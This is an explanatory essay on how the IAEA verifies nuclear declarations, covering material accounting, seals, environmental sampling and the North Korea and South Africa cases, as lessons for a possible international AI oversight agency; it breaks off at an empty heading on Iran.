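# Can an international agency settle disputed technical claims? The IAEA's record and its lessons for AI oversight

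## What is the IAEA, and what would it mean for it to settle a disputed claim?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and checks that they do not use it to make weapons. Its founding charter, the Statute, took effect on 29 July 1957. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) contains the full text.

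Governments set the agency up because the same technology can produce electricity and bombs. A plant that enriches uranium for reactor fuel can also enrich it further for a warhead. In his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that states with surplus fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) contribute it to an international bank for civilian use. Somebody would have to run the bank and make sure that recipients were not building weapons, and the negotiations that followed produced the IAEA.

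Article II of the Statute gives the agency two tasks. It is to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity", and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody uses its assistance for a military purpose. Much of the Statute deals with promotion, including long articles on supplying fuel and approving joint projects. Safeguards are the inspections, measurements and analysis by which the agency verifies that nuclear material does not go to weapons. At first, under Article III, the agency could apply them only to material and equipment that it had supplied or supervised, unless the states concerned asked it to cover more. A government that built its own reactor and fuelled it with its own uranium did not have to accept inspections.

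### The treaty and the two agreements

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) turned this optional service into a duty for most of the world. It opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in March 1970, according to the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022). The treaty text, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, divides the parties into two classes. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party promises in Article II not to acquire nuclear weapons, and in Article III to accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. In exchange, Article IV gives it a right to civilian nuclear technology, and Article VI commits all parties,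 including the five nuclear-weapon states, to negotiate towards disarmament. Article X allows any party to leave on three months' notice if it judges for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

To meet its duty under Article III, a state without nuclear weapons signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which places all its nuclear material under IAEA verification. The arrangement resembles a financial audit, in that the state keeps accounts of its material and the agency checks them with its own measurements. The template for these agreements, INFCIRC/153 (hosted by the Federation of American Scientists), limits how far the agency can intrude. The agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs, must avoid hampering the country's economic development, and must obtain the state's consent to the inspectors it proposes to send.

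The other kind of agreement, the Additional Protocol, supplements the first. It gives the agency more information (on nuclear research, uranium mining and nuclear-related trade, for example) and short-notice access to places beyond the declared facilities. Additional Protocols follow a model that the agency's member states adopted in 1997, and no state has to sign one. In 2024, according to the IAEA, 182 states had comprehensive agreements in force, and 137 of them also had Additional Protocols. The other 45 had accepted the basic audit without the wider access.

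### Correctness and completeness

An inspector can ask whether a state's declaration is correct and whether it is complete, and the difference between these questions helps show what the protocol adds. A declaration is correct if what it lists is accurate, for example if the enriched uranium recorded in a store is there in the recorded amount. It is complete if the state declared everything. An inspector can test correctness by going to the store and measuring. Completeness is much harder to test because it requires some assurance about places no inspector has visited.

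For its first two decades of work under comprehensive agreements, the agency concentrated on whether states' declarations were correct, visiting declared facilities and evaluating them one at a time. The discovery in 1991 that Iraq, a party to the treaty, had run a secret weapons programme exposed the weakness of this approach. In a series of decisions between 1991 and 1993, member states confirmed that the agency had the right and the obligation to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct. They claimed no new power, since the template for the agreements already covered "all" nuclear material and its negotiators had rejected a proposal to limit inspection to what a state reported. Some governments still sometimes contest the point, and a legal right to look for undeclared material is of little use without the practical means of finding it, some of which the Additional Protocol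 supplies.

The difference shows in the agency's annual conclusions. Of the 137 states with both agreements in 2024, the IAEA concluded for 75 that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities, which is called the "broader conclusion". For another 61, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. A state in the second group is not necessarily under suspicion. For Ukraine, for example, the agency was able to draw the narrower conclusion for 2025 despite the war, as the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna noted with appreciation. The EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, regretted that the agency had again been unable to draw the broader one.

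### The route of a finding

Article XII.C of the Statute sets out what happens when inspectors discover a problem. It gives separate roles to two bodies that news reports often both call "the IAEA". The Secretariat is the professional staff under the Director General. They inspect, analyse and report, and a technical conclusion they report is a finding. The Board of Governors is made up of 35 member states, and only the Board can determine that a state is in non-compliance with its obligations.

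| Who acts | What they may decide | What they may not decide | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and analysts | Whether the evidence fits the state's account | Whether the state is formally in non-compliance | XII.C |
| Director General | In practice, when and in what words to report a problem to the Board | What the Board makes of the report | VII.B, XII.C |
| Board of Governors | Whether non-compliance has occurred, by majority vote if necessary | Whether the state mends its ways, or what the UN does | VI.E, XII.C |
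| General Conference of all members | Whether to suspend a persistent violator's membership rights, by a two-thirds vote on the Board's recommendation | Whether the violator opens its sites | XIX.B |

On paper, the IAEA's response to non-compliance is automatic. Inspectors "shall report" any non-compliance, and the Director General "shall thereupon transmit" the report to the Board. If the Board finds non-compliance, it must call on the state to remedy it and must inform all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, an article on the procedure, lists these as numbered steps.

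In practice, the process is looser at nearly every step. Findlay (2016), in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*, recounts that the agency's legal office advised Mohamed ElBaradei, Director General in 2003, that he had discretion over whether and when to report non-compliance and whether to use the word at all. The Board may receive a report of a clear breach and not refer it to the Security Council. It prefers consensus to voting, often asks for more verification instead of reaching a verdict, and hesitates to refer a fellow member. It reported Romania and Libya to the Council "for information purposes only", and the Council accordingly took no action.

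INFCIRC/153, the template agreement, gives the Board discretion by using "may" where the Statute uses "shall". The Board may report a state to the UN if it finds that the agency is unable to verify that no diversion has occurred. It must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to offer reassurance. The state may also take part in Board discussions of how to interpret its agreement, but it has little recourse after a finding. Although most disputes over the agreement can go to arbitration, the template expressly excludes disputes over this type of finding.

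Nobody has defined non-compliance, either. Alvira (2026) suggests in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* that the member states left the term open to allow flexibility in unusual cases. Without a definition, even counts of the cases differ. Findlay counted eight significant ones, beginning with Iraq in 1991, while the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2022) counted six in total.

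The division of labour is supposed to keep politics out of the technical work. Under Article VII of the Statute, the Director General and staff may not seek or receive instructions from anyone outside the agency, and member states promise not to try to influence them. The same article places the Director General under the "authority" and "control" of the Board, whose members are governments. Governments may therefore supervise him collectively through the Board, though none may try to influence him on its own. A sceptical state can point to that supervision when it wants to call a technical report political.

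### No power to compel

The agency cannot force a state to do anything at any point on this route. It has no police and no right to force entry. If a state fails to correct a breach, the Board may cut off the agency's technical assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment, and the General Conference may suspend the state's privileges as a member. Fischer and Szasz found almost no other formal sanctions behind safeguards. These penalties hurt a country that depends on the agency's help, but a country able to build its own enrichment plant probably doesn't. The Security Council has enforcement powers under the UN Charter, but its members decide whether to use them, any of the five permanent members can veto their use, and nothing in the Statute obliges the Council to act on a referral.

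The Board's September 2026 vote to refer Iran to the UN shows how little a referral does by itself. The vote was 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that Iran dismissed it as one more political resolution. According to the Jamaica Gleaner's *World News September 10 2026* (2026), Iran had given inspectors no access to the affected nuclear sites since Israel and the United States struck them in June 2025.

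### What a finding establishes

Even an undisputed finding covers less than people often assume. Under INFCIRC/153, the aim of safeguards is the timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material to weapons "or for purposes unknown". The technical conclusion from inspecting a declared site is a statement, for each accounting area, of how much material is unaccounted for over a given period, with the margin of error. Moving from these figures to a judgement about a whole country depends on the methods inspectors use.

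A finding of "no diversion detected" covers only what inspectors searched, so it does not establish that a state has no weapons programme. A state could hold material at a site unknown to inspectors. It could also design a warhead, or test the conventional explosives that would set one off, without using any uranium, and that work lies largely outside traditional safeguards. The template also allows a state to withdraw material from inspection for a military use other than explosives, provided that it informs the agency and agrees on arrangements.

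A finding of non-compliance also does not confirm a secret weapons programme, as Alvira stresses, since the agency has only to show that a state broke its obligations or that material may be missing. The Board can also reach a third, intermediate finding, that the agency is "not able to verify" that nothing is missing. This describes the limits of what inspectors know, though it is easy to mistake for an accusation. The state must then clear up the doubt, whether or not it is guilty.

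### When is a claim settled?

A disputed technical claim is a statement of fact about a technology or programme that one party asserts and another denies, and that measurement or inspection could in principle test. An example is "This plant has never enriched uranium beyond 5 per cent." The statement "This government wants a bomb" does not qualify, at least not directly, because instruments cannot measure intentions, although physical evidence may make one account of them hard to believe.

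Settling a claim of this sort for people who distrust one another takes expert authority, which means that others accept a body's statements of fact because of its competence and impartiality, without redoing the work. In the nuclear case, others mostly could not redo the work, because INFCIRC/153 bars the agency from sharing what it learns in a country with other states or the public, apart from what the Board needs and some summary data that the inspected state agrees to release. A government without its own intelligence on the country has to accept or reject the inspectors' findings without checking them.

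Three tests determine whether the agency has settled a claim: whether the technical question was resolved, whether the disputing parties accepted the answer, and whether decisions followed it. An agency can pass the first test and fail the others because its inspectors are responsible only for the evidence, while governments with their own interests decide whether to believe it and how to respond.

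People now ask whether an international agency could settle disputed claims about artificial intelligence too. Developers state what their most powerful models can and cannot do, and how much computing power they used to train them. Governments make claims about their own AI programmes and their rivals'. Outsiders mostly cannot check these claims, because the parties making them hold the models, chips and records. Some people who find this intolerable have called for an AI agency modelled on the IAEA, so it is useful to know how well the IAEA has done.

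## How do inspectors turn measurements into a finding?

The audit of a state's nuclear material begins at the individual plant, where the operator records the uranium and plutonium that arrive, leave and stay. The government sends reports based on those records to Vienna, and inspectors compare both with the material on the site. From time to time the operator takes stock, measuring what is in the plant, and closes the books for the period. The difference between the books and the stock is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

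**MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock**

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg, ships 40 kg and measures 109 kg at the end. Its records show it should have 110 kg, so 1 kg is unaccounted for.

Whether that kilogram matters depends on the type of plant. Inspectors can count the solid fuel assemblies in a power reactor, so its MUF should be zero, and any other figure points to a mistake or a missing item. In a plant that processes nuclear material as powder, liquid or gas, some MUF is normal, according to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, because no scale or chemical analysis is exact. To judge whether measurement error could explain a discrepancy, inspectors combine the errors in every term of the equation into σ (sigma), the standard deviation of the MUF.

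Inspectors also need to know how much material matters. The agency uses a threshold called the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The threshold is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is uranium containing at least 20 per cent uranium-235. These amounts allow for losses in manufacture, so they are more than the physical minimum for a bomb.

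The agency also considers how quickly each material could be made into bomb components. It estimates that a state with everything else ready could do this in seven to ten days with plutonium metal, one to three months with the plutonium in spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months with low-enriched uranium. A store of plutonium metal therefore needs much more frequent checks than a store of fresh reactor fuel.

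### When would a loss show?

Inspectors begin by assuming that nothing is missing, and choose how often they are willing to raise a false alarm. If they accept one in 5 per cent of honest accounts, they investigate whenever the MUF exceeds 1.645σ. When an amount M really has gone, the chance that they detect the loss is

**Φ(M/σ − 1.645)**

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below the value in the brackets.

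In a hypothetical small plant where σ is 0.6 kg, the alarm threshold is about 1 kg. If somebody removes 2 kg of plutonium, a quarter of a significant quantity, M/σ is 3.33 and the chance of detecting the loss from the accounts alone is about 95 per cent.

Suppose a reprocessing plant extracts eight tonnes of plutonium a year from spent reactor fuel. The glossary gives an expected uncertainty of 1 per cent for this type of plant, so σ is 80 kg and the alarm threshold is about 132 kg. If somebody removes 8 kg, which is one significant quantity, the chance of detection is about 6 per cent. The alarm would go off 5 per cent of the time even if nothing were missing, so the test is nearly useless for detecting a loss of this size. Inspectors would have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a theft only if it reached about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

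The 1 per cent benchmark dates from the 1970s, and a newer plant may have a smaller measurement error. Even if σ fell to 20 kg, the chance of detecting an 8 kg loss would rise only to about 11 per cent. The agency also usually wants fewer false alarms than this example allows, because its staff must investigate each one. The glossary's suggested rate is 1 per cent. With the original values of σ, that rate lowers the chance of detection to 84 per cent at the small plant and just over 1 per cent at the large one.

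An operator who understands this can divert material without falsifying any record, by keeping each theft well inside the margin of error. The agency counters this by adding up the MUF over several periods and looking for a trend. This works against random errors, which tend to cancel out over many measurements. It works less well against systematic errors, such as a scale that always reads slightly low, because they recur in every measurement and add up to a trend much like the one steady theft would produce.

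So far the operator's numbers have been honest. To test whether they are, inspectors measure a random sample of items for themselves, and the glossary gives a formula for how many:

**n = N(1 − β^(1/D))**

Here N is the number of items in the store, β is the acceptable chance of missing the theft, and D is the number of items a thief must empty to get the target amount. If a store holds 200 cans with 1 kg of plutonium in each, a thief must empty eight to get a significant quantity. Inspectors who want a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one empty can must measure 51.

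The thief could instead take 40 g from each of the 200 cans. Every can would then be short, but only a precise instrument would reveal it, so inspectors split the sample between quick checks and exact ones. For the quick checks, they use detectors that pick up gamma rays and neutrons from a closed container. At storage ponds, they use a viewing device to look for the blue glow around spent fuel, which a dummy assembly would not produce. For the exact checks, they send small amounts of material to the agency's laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria. They may also inspect two plants at about the same time, so that a state cannot fill a gap at one by borrowing material from the other.

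### What seals and cameras add

Measuring is slow and inspectors are not always on site, so they seal containers they have measured. If nobody has opened a container by their next visit, they can rely on the earlier measurement. Cameras record what moves between visits. Together, seals and cameras provide continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where material is and what has happened to it. This record is especially valuable at a large reprocessing plant, where the material accounts are a poor guide. Anyone trying to take 8 kg of plutonium from such a plant would have to get it past cameras, and perhaps radiation detectors at the exits, as well as avoid detection through the accounts.

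A break in the record does not prove theft, since a forklift can accidentally break a seal. The agency resolves the doubt by measuring the material again. This may not be enough if a state has kept inspectors out for a long time. Later access will not necessarily show what happened during the gap, according to an explainer republished by Georgia Tech.

*Of Broken Seals and Broken Promises* (Weichselbraun, 2019) shows how much work goes into one of these devices. Weichselbraun, an anthropologist, interned in the agency's safeguards department and traced the path of its most common seal, a metal button three-quarters of an inch across. Inspectors used about 22,000 a year. Each cost up to $40, of which only $3 was for the material and the rest was for administration.

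A manufacturer in the United States stamped the agency's initials and a six-digit number on each seal's copper-coloured cap. At a laboratory south of Vienna, technicians punched two holes in the brass-coloured disc that fits the cap. They dropped hot solder into the cap and scratched it as it set, which gave each seal a pattern that was hard to forge. At headquarters, other technicians photographed both parts and stored the pictures in a database with the seal's number.

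An inspector then took the seal to a nuclear plant, threaded wire through the holes and around the handle of, say, a vault door, and tied a triple knot. She snapped the cap over the knot and noted the seal's number and location. The seal might stay in place for up to three years. When it came back to Vienna, technicians cut it open and compared the scratches with the photograph.

If the scratches matched and the knot was sound, the technicians recorded the seal as verified. If they found a slip knot, they recorded it as unverified, because somebody could have undone the knot and tied it again. The response depended on what had been behind the seal. For a box of the inspectors' own equipment, resetting the equipment might be enough. For a large amount of nuclear material, the inspector would look at the camera footage, ask the plant's operators what had happened and arrange an urgent visit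 to count everything again. One inspector told Weichselbraun that results were satisfactory 99.9 per cent of the time.

The technicians trusted the metal seal because, as far as they knew, nobody had defeated it in more than forty years of use. Weichselbraun cites a specialist's reply that, by definition, nobody detects a defeated seal. The objection is fair, so the $3 seal matters less than the photographs, paperwork and cameras around it, which a cheat would also have to beat.

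The IAEA's 2022 glossary describes two types of seal in current use. Passive seals, such as the metal button, have no electronics, and inspectors use each one only once. With some models, they can check the markings on the spot with an electronic reader instead of sending the seal to Vienna. Active seals are reusable. A battery-powered circuit monitors the loop, which may be a fibre-optic cable, and keeps an encrypted log of each opening and closing. Staff can monitor some of these seals remotely. Neither type records why somebody opened it, and governments clashed over that question when Iran removed seals in 2005 and 2006.

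### How Iraq passed inspection

All these methods start from what a state has declared. Until 1991, Iraq's declared material passed inspection while the government ran a very large secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War.

Hibbs (2015), in *Iran and the Evolution of Safeguards*, identifies two gaps in safeguards that Iraq used for its secret nuclear programme. First, the standard agreement did not require states to routinely declare uranium in the earliest stages of processing, before it is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment. Second, inspectors on an ordinary visit could go only to agreed points within declared facilities, and Iraq did much of the secret work at places they had no routine right to enter. The accounts for declared material could therefore balance while the secret work went on elsewhere.

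The agency's one way to look at undeclared places was a special inspection, which it could request if it judged a state's information inadequate. Access to those places required the state's agreement. According to Hibbs, the agency largely avoided requesting special inspections because doing so seemed confrontational.

*Transforming IAEA Safeguards Culture* (Findlay, 2021) examines the unwritten assumptions that led the agency's safeguards staff to hold back. Staff assumed that no state would deliberately break its promises, least of all by building secret nuclear plants alongside its declared ones. They saw their job as detecting the diversion of declared material, and thought searching for anything else would be a "witch hunt". They also assumed that special inspections were unusable because governments would object. The agency could not officially use intelligence, press reports or outside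 research in its safeguards decisions, so it received little information that might have challenged these beliefs.

Some insiders had noticed the problem. Roger Howsley, who worked for British Nuclear Fuels, asked his director why safeguards covered only declared material, since nobody would divert material they had declared. By Howsley's account, the director tapped him on the head and told him he would understand eventually.

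It is harder to explain how the assumptions took hold, since the agreements never limited inspection to declared material. Yet Rudolf Rometsch, who headed the safeguards department from 1969 to 1978, remembered the negotiations as ruling out any search for clandestine plants. Findlay suggests that governments had second thoughts about how much they had agreed to, that the agency was busy with the large task of building a system for declared material, and that inspectors trained as engineers preferred things they could measure. New staff then mistook the habit of checking only declared material for a rule. When Laura Rockwood, later a senior legal adviser, joined in 1985, she found that even the agency's lawyers held the same belief. In 1993 Rich Hooper, who had helped to shape the standard agreement, looked into how the assumptions had taken hold and concluded that there was no answer.

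Much of this evidence comes from recollections after the failure, when people already knew what the inspectors had missed. But it fits the legal explanation well. Inspectors had few rights outside declared sites and hardly used the ones they had. The lack of known major violations before Iraq reassured them that the system worked, though successful cheating would have produced the same record.

### The reforms of the 1990s

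The agency began with changes that its existing agreements allowed. For example, states now have to give preliminary design information about a new nuclear plant as soon as they decide to build it, which gives inspectors time to plan how to monitor it. In 1993 the agency launched Programme 93+2, which sorted further proposals by whether they needed new legal authority. Those that did went into the model Additional Protocol of 1997.

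The protocol addresses both gaps that Iraq had used by requiring wider reporting and access. Governments that sign it must report on the early stages of the fuel cycle and on research that involves no nuclear material, both of which the standard agreement left out. But a government with something to hide may decline to sign.

The agency also started to use information from outside the inspected state. Satellite images can reveal construction at places that no inspector has visited, as they did at two sites in Iran in 2002, but they show little of what goes on inside a building. Intelligence from other governments can be more specific. Hibbs credits intelligence agencies, rather than the IAEA's own work, with finding Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. But governments choose what to pass on, may have an interest in the outcome, and can be badly wrong, as the United States was about Iraq in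 2002 and 2003. The value of a tip therefore depends on whether inspectors can check it on the ground.

Habits may have changed more slowly than the rules. Findlay finds that the agency now encourages its inspectors to investigate and to ask whether a declaration is complete. He also says that nobody knows what assumptions its staff hold today, because nobody has surveyed them in enough depth.

### Environmental sampling, step by step

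The most important technical addition was environmental sampling, the search for microscopic traces of nuclear material on surfaces or in soil, water and plants. Inspectors first used swipe samples on a large scale in Iraq after the war. The method works because it is difficult to handle uranium or plutonium without leaving particles behind, even in a room that looks clean.

Because the method is so sensitive, a stray particle could produce a false result, so technicians assemble the sampling kits in a clean room. At least two people normally take the samples. One wipes the surface with a very clean cotton cloth, and the other assists without touching the cloth. Before entering the building, they swipe their own hands and clothing so that a laboratory can later check whether they brought in any particles it finds.

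The sampler wipes neighbouring patches of the same surface with several cloths. These replicate swipes serve as a split sample. The agency can send some to different laboratories to compare the results, and keep one in case somebody disputes them. The results do not have to match exactly, because particles are scattered unevenly and one cloth may pick up a grain that the next one misses.

The samples go first to the agency's Environmental Sample Laboratory at Seibersdorf, where staff screen each one with gamma-ray and X-ray instruments to measure its radioactivity and check for uranium or plutonium. The agency can send samples for further analysis to its Network of Analytical Laboratories, a group of laboratories in member states that it has tested and approved. These samples carry code numbers that hide their country of origin, so an analyst who wanted to help or harm a particular government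 would not know which result to alter. It is also harder for a state to dispute a result that laboratories in several countries have reached independently.

A laboratory can examine a sample in two ways. In bulk analysis, chemists dissolve the whole swipe and measure the amount and average composition of the uranium or plutonium in it. In particle analysis, they pick out single grains about a thousandth of a millimetre across and measure each one.

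Measuring particles individually, rather than only their average, can decide a case. If a swipe held 100 uranium particles of equal size, 99 of them enriched to 4 per cent and one to 60 per cent, the average would be about 4.6 per cent, which would suit a plant that makes ordinary reactor fuel. Only particle analysis would show that somebody had handled uranium enriched far beyond what such a plant needs.

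Analysts can find the revealing particle by placing the particles on a detector film and exposing them to neutrons. Particles containing uranium-235 or plutonium-239 undergo fission and leave tracks, which analysts make visible by etching the film. They then vaporise the chosen particle on a hot filament and sort its atoms by mass to measure the proportions of the isotopes. Alternatively, they can use a beam of ions to knock atoms off each particle and make the same kind of measurement.

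Inspectors use earlier samples to build a baseline of what past work at the site should have left behind, then compare the new results with it. If the results do not fit the state's declaration, inspectors ask the state to explain. A particle shows what somebody handled but not, by itself, who handled it or where, so there may be an innocent explanation, such as second-hand equipment that carried it from another country. A clean result is not conclusive either, because the state may have renovated the room or inspectors may have swiped the wrong one.

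Under a comprehensive agreement, inspectors may take environmental samples only where they already have access, and the Additional Protocol adds more places. The protocol also allows sampling across a wide area to look for unknown plants, but only after the Board has approved the method and the agency has consulted the state.

### From evidence to wording

The agency may hold accounting records, seals, camera footage, laboratory results, satellite images and intelligence about the same country. The Secretariat has to turn this evidence into a finding that governments can act on. Software already helps staff sort open sources and review footage, but it cannot recommend conclusions, according to the IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), so people have to weigh the evidence.

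Inspectors used to turn measurements into findings mostly plant by plant. Between 1988 and 1995, the agency drew up standard criteria that set the number and thoroughness of checks by the type of plant and the material in it, whatever the country. Under the approach that replaced them, analysts start with the state as a whole and map the technically plausible ways it could acquire one significant quantity of nuclear material. For example, it could divert declared spent fuel, secretly extract the plutonium at a declared plant and turn it into metal at a hidden site. The analysts identify the steps the state would have to take and plan inspections to detect them, without judging whether the government intends to take them.

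How the agency carries out the plan depends on six factors:

- the state's agreements with the agency and the conclusion last drawn about it
- its nuclear industry and technical abilities
- the quality of its own accounting system
- the measures that inspectors can apply there
- how well it cooperates
- the agency's past experience in the country

Hibbs describes how some governments, Russia above all, have feared that this approach could bring arbitrary or additional obligations. The IAEA replies that the approach creates no new rights or duties, that the list of factors is exhaustive, and that staff assess them objectively. Applying identical rules to every country leaves little room for favouritism, but it directs inspectors to the countries with the most plants, which are not necessarily the ones that raise the most doubt. Tailoring the plan to each country makes better use of inspectors,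 but assessing a factor like cooperation takes more judgement than counting reactors. A government that receives extra attention can call the choice political, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether the government is right because the plans are internal documents.

The Secretariat ends its evaluation of a state by choosing which conclusion to report. It can draw the broader conclusion only if it has found no indications of diversion of declared material, undeclared production or processing at declared sites, or undeclared material or activities elsewhere in the country. Otherwise, it may still draw the narrower conclusion, which covers only declared material.

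Sometimes the IAEA draws no conclusion. In 2025 it said that it could no longer reach one for states that still have the original version of the small quantities protocol, an arrangement that exempts countries with little or no nuclear material from most routine checks. The original version gives inspectors too little access to support a conclusion, but these states are not under suspicion. The EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, noted "with grave concern" that the agency could draw no conclusion for 2025 about material that Iran had previously declared at several of its facilities. A missing conclusion can therefore reflect either outdated paperwork or a serious confrontation, and readers need the accompanying explanation to tell which.

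The IAEA can use stronger language when questions remain open. In a statement on Iran, its Director General said that until Iran helped to resolve the outstanding issues, the agency "will not be in a position to provide assurance" that the country's nuclear programme was exclusively peaceful. He added that the agency could not ignore a stockpile of more than 400 kg of highly enriched uranium. The stockpile is a measured fact and the refusal to give assurance is a judgement about how much remains unknown, but neither is a finding that Iran is building a weapon.

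## When a state's own account was in doubt, did the evidence settle it?

After Iraq, the agency resolved to check whether a state's declaration was complete as well as correct, and North Korea was an early case. The country had joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. The next month it gave the agency a list of its nuclear material, and inspectors arrived to check it.

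### North Korea: one separation or several?

The dispute was about the Radiochemical Laboratory, a nearly finished plant at Yongbyon for separating plutonium from spent reactor fuel. North Korea showed inspectors plutonium and liquid waste, and said both came from a single run of the plant in 1990. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), inspectors sampled both, and by July 1992 the results no longer fitted that account.

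Physics allows a laboratory to date a separation without relying on the operator's records. One isotope in the plutonium, plutonium-241, has a half-life of about 14.3 years and decays into americium-241. Chemical separation removes almost all the americium, which sets the clock to zero. From then on, each atom of plutonium-241 that decays leaves an atom of americium behind. Americium-241 has a half-life of more than 430 years, so nearly all of it is still there a few years later. After t years the ratio between the two is approximately

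**americium-241 / plutonium-241 = 2^(t/14.3) − 1**

This gives a ratio of about 0.05 one year after separation, 0.10 after two years and 0.16 after three. Plutonium separated in mid-1990 and measured in mid-1992 should therefore show a ratio of about 0.10. A sample with a ratio of 0.16 would have to come from a separation in 1989, even if the operator's logbook gave a different date.

If an operator blends one-year-old and three-year-old plutonium in equal parts, the ratio is again about 0.10, and an analyst with only that sample would wrongly conclude that there had been one separation two years earlier. It therefore helps to sample in several places and look at other isotopes. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more of its plutonium turns into heavier isotopes, so the isotope mix is a rough record of the fuel's history. The waste contains a little plutonium that the process failed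 to recover. If product and waste come from the same run, their plutonium should have the same isotope mix.

In North Korea, the plutonium matched neither the government's declared history of the fuel nor the waste, which pointed to more than one reprocessing run. According to a fact sheet in the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book*, this implied that the country had undeclared plutonium.

The samples could not show how much undeclared plutonium there was. In January 1993 agency officials told the North Koreans that it might amount to "grams or kilograms", which could mean anything from enough for a laboratory experiment to a large part of the amount needed for a bomb. Waste from earlier runs could have narrowed the range, because its volume and composition would show roughly how much plutonium those runs had produced. The agency had reason to believe that two sites at Yongbyon were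 connected with such waste. Its officials had briefly visited one in September 1992 and seen what appeared to be a one-storey building under military control. Later information indicated that the building also had a level below ground.

North Korea refused to let the inspectors back. It objected that the sites were military and had nothing to do with its nuclear work, and that the agency was using information from a third party. The agency answered that a military site was not exempt if there was reason to think it relevant. It added that its own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration, so it could not ignore what it had been told about the two sites. The order of events strengthened this reply, because the laboratory results had given the agency a reason to look before outside information helped it decide where.

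On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, the Director General, requested a special inspection, a procedure that the agency had largely avoided before Iraq. The Board backed him on 25 February and asked for a report within a month. On 12 March North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT and accused the Secretariat of abandoning its impartiality, a charge that Blix called unfair.

On 1 April the Board found North Korea "in non-compliance with its obligations under its Safeguards Agreement", and found separately that the agency was "not able to verify" that no material had gone to weapons. The breach that Blix reported was the refusal of access, so the Board could act without proving what was under the building. Neither finding established that North Korea had hidden plutonium, so the original question stayed open.

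The referral had consequences, but not the ones the inspectors wanted. It helped set off a crisis that the United States and North Korea ended by negotiation in 1994. Their deal froze the plants at Yongbyon and postponed the full accounting of past plutonium until a much later stage. In 1999 the IAEA still could not verify that the 1992 declaration was correct and complete. The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2002) records that North Korea disabled the seals and cameras at the frozen plants in December 2002. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006.

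### South Africa: how do you inspect a bomb that no longer exists?

South Africa joined the NPT in 1991 with a stock of highly enriched uranium, and had long been suspected of building a bomb. That year the agency's General Conference asked the Director General to verify that the country's inventory was complete. The Belfer Center, a research institute at Harvard, points out that the inventory contained no reference to a weapons programme. The government had dismantled one before it signed its safeguards agreement, as President F. W. de Klerk announced on 24 March 1993. *South Africa's Nuclear Weapon Program* (Pabian, 1995) puts the number of dismantled weapons at six.

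By then inspectors had been working on the inventory for more than a year. A former director in the safeguards department and two serving officials described the work in the agency's magazine, in *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995). The inspectors used the accounts of the time to establish what material the country had produced and how much. The article stresses how much help they needed from the South African authorities, who had to give them access to closed plants and operating archives.

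The arithmetic of enrichment shows why archives matter so much. An enrichment plant does not create or destroy uranium-235. Everything that enters in the feed leaves either in the product or in the depleted waste, called tails. If an inspector knows the quantity of feed F and the share of uranium-235 in the feed, product and tails (f, p and w), the quantity of product is

**P = F × (f − w) / (p − w)**

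A hypothetical plant uses 100 tonnes of natural uranium, which is 0.711 per cent uranium-235, to make a product enriched to 90 per cent. If the tails average 0.30 per cent, it makes about 458 kg of product. If they average 0.27 per cent, it makes about 491 kg. The extra 33 kg contains some 30 kg of uranium-235, which is more than a significant quantity, so an error of 0.03 percentage points in the tails figure can hide enough material for a bomb.

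Inspectors who have only the government's totals cannot rule out an error of this size. If they also have the plant's operating records and access to the stored tails, they can reconstruct production period by period and take their own measurements, although some uncertainty remains. Only the state can provide these records, and a state with something to hide could alter or destroy them.

De Klerk's announcement complicated the task, as von Baeckmann and colleagues acknowledge. The weapons had been dismantled, so the inspectors could not count or weigh them. They had to establish that the uranium from the weapons was back in the declared stock and that the sites where South Africa had made them were no longer used for that purpose. But the announcement also gave the inspectors a new way to test the government's account, because the amount of uranium from the dismantled weapons now had to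 match the production records and the uranium in storage.

Later in 1993 the agency reported that it had found nothing to suggest that the inventory was incomplete or that any part of the weapons programme survived. This finding was based on an absence of evidence and was subject to the margin of error in the uranium balance. Even so, inspectors could say much less about North Korea that year. The South African government accepted the finding, which supported its own account, and the agency went on to inspect the country's material routinely.

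South Africa is often held up as the model of verified disarmament, and in most respects it deserves to be. Stumpf (1995), who headed the country's Atomic Energy Corporation, devoted a section of his history of the programme to the agency's "completeness investigation". But the president, rather than the inspectors, settled the question that had troubled other governments for years when he said that South Africa had built a bomb. Inspectors could have confirmed every kilogram in the inventory without learning that some of the material had been inside weapons, because an inventory doesn't record what material was once used for. Their work made his statement credible, especially his claim that the programme had stopped, which outsiders had most reason to doubt.

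### Iran: where did the particles come from?

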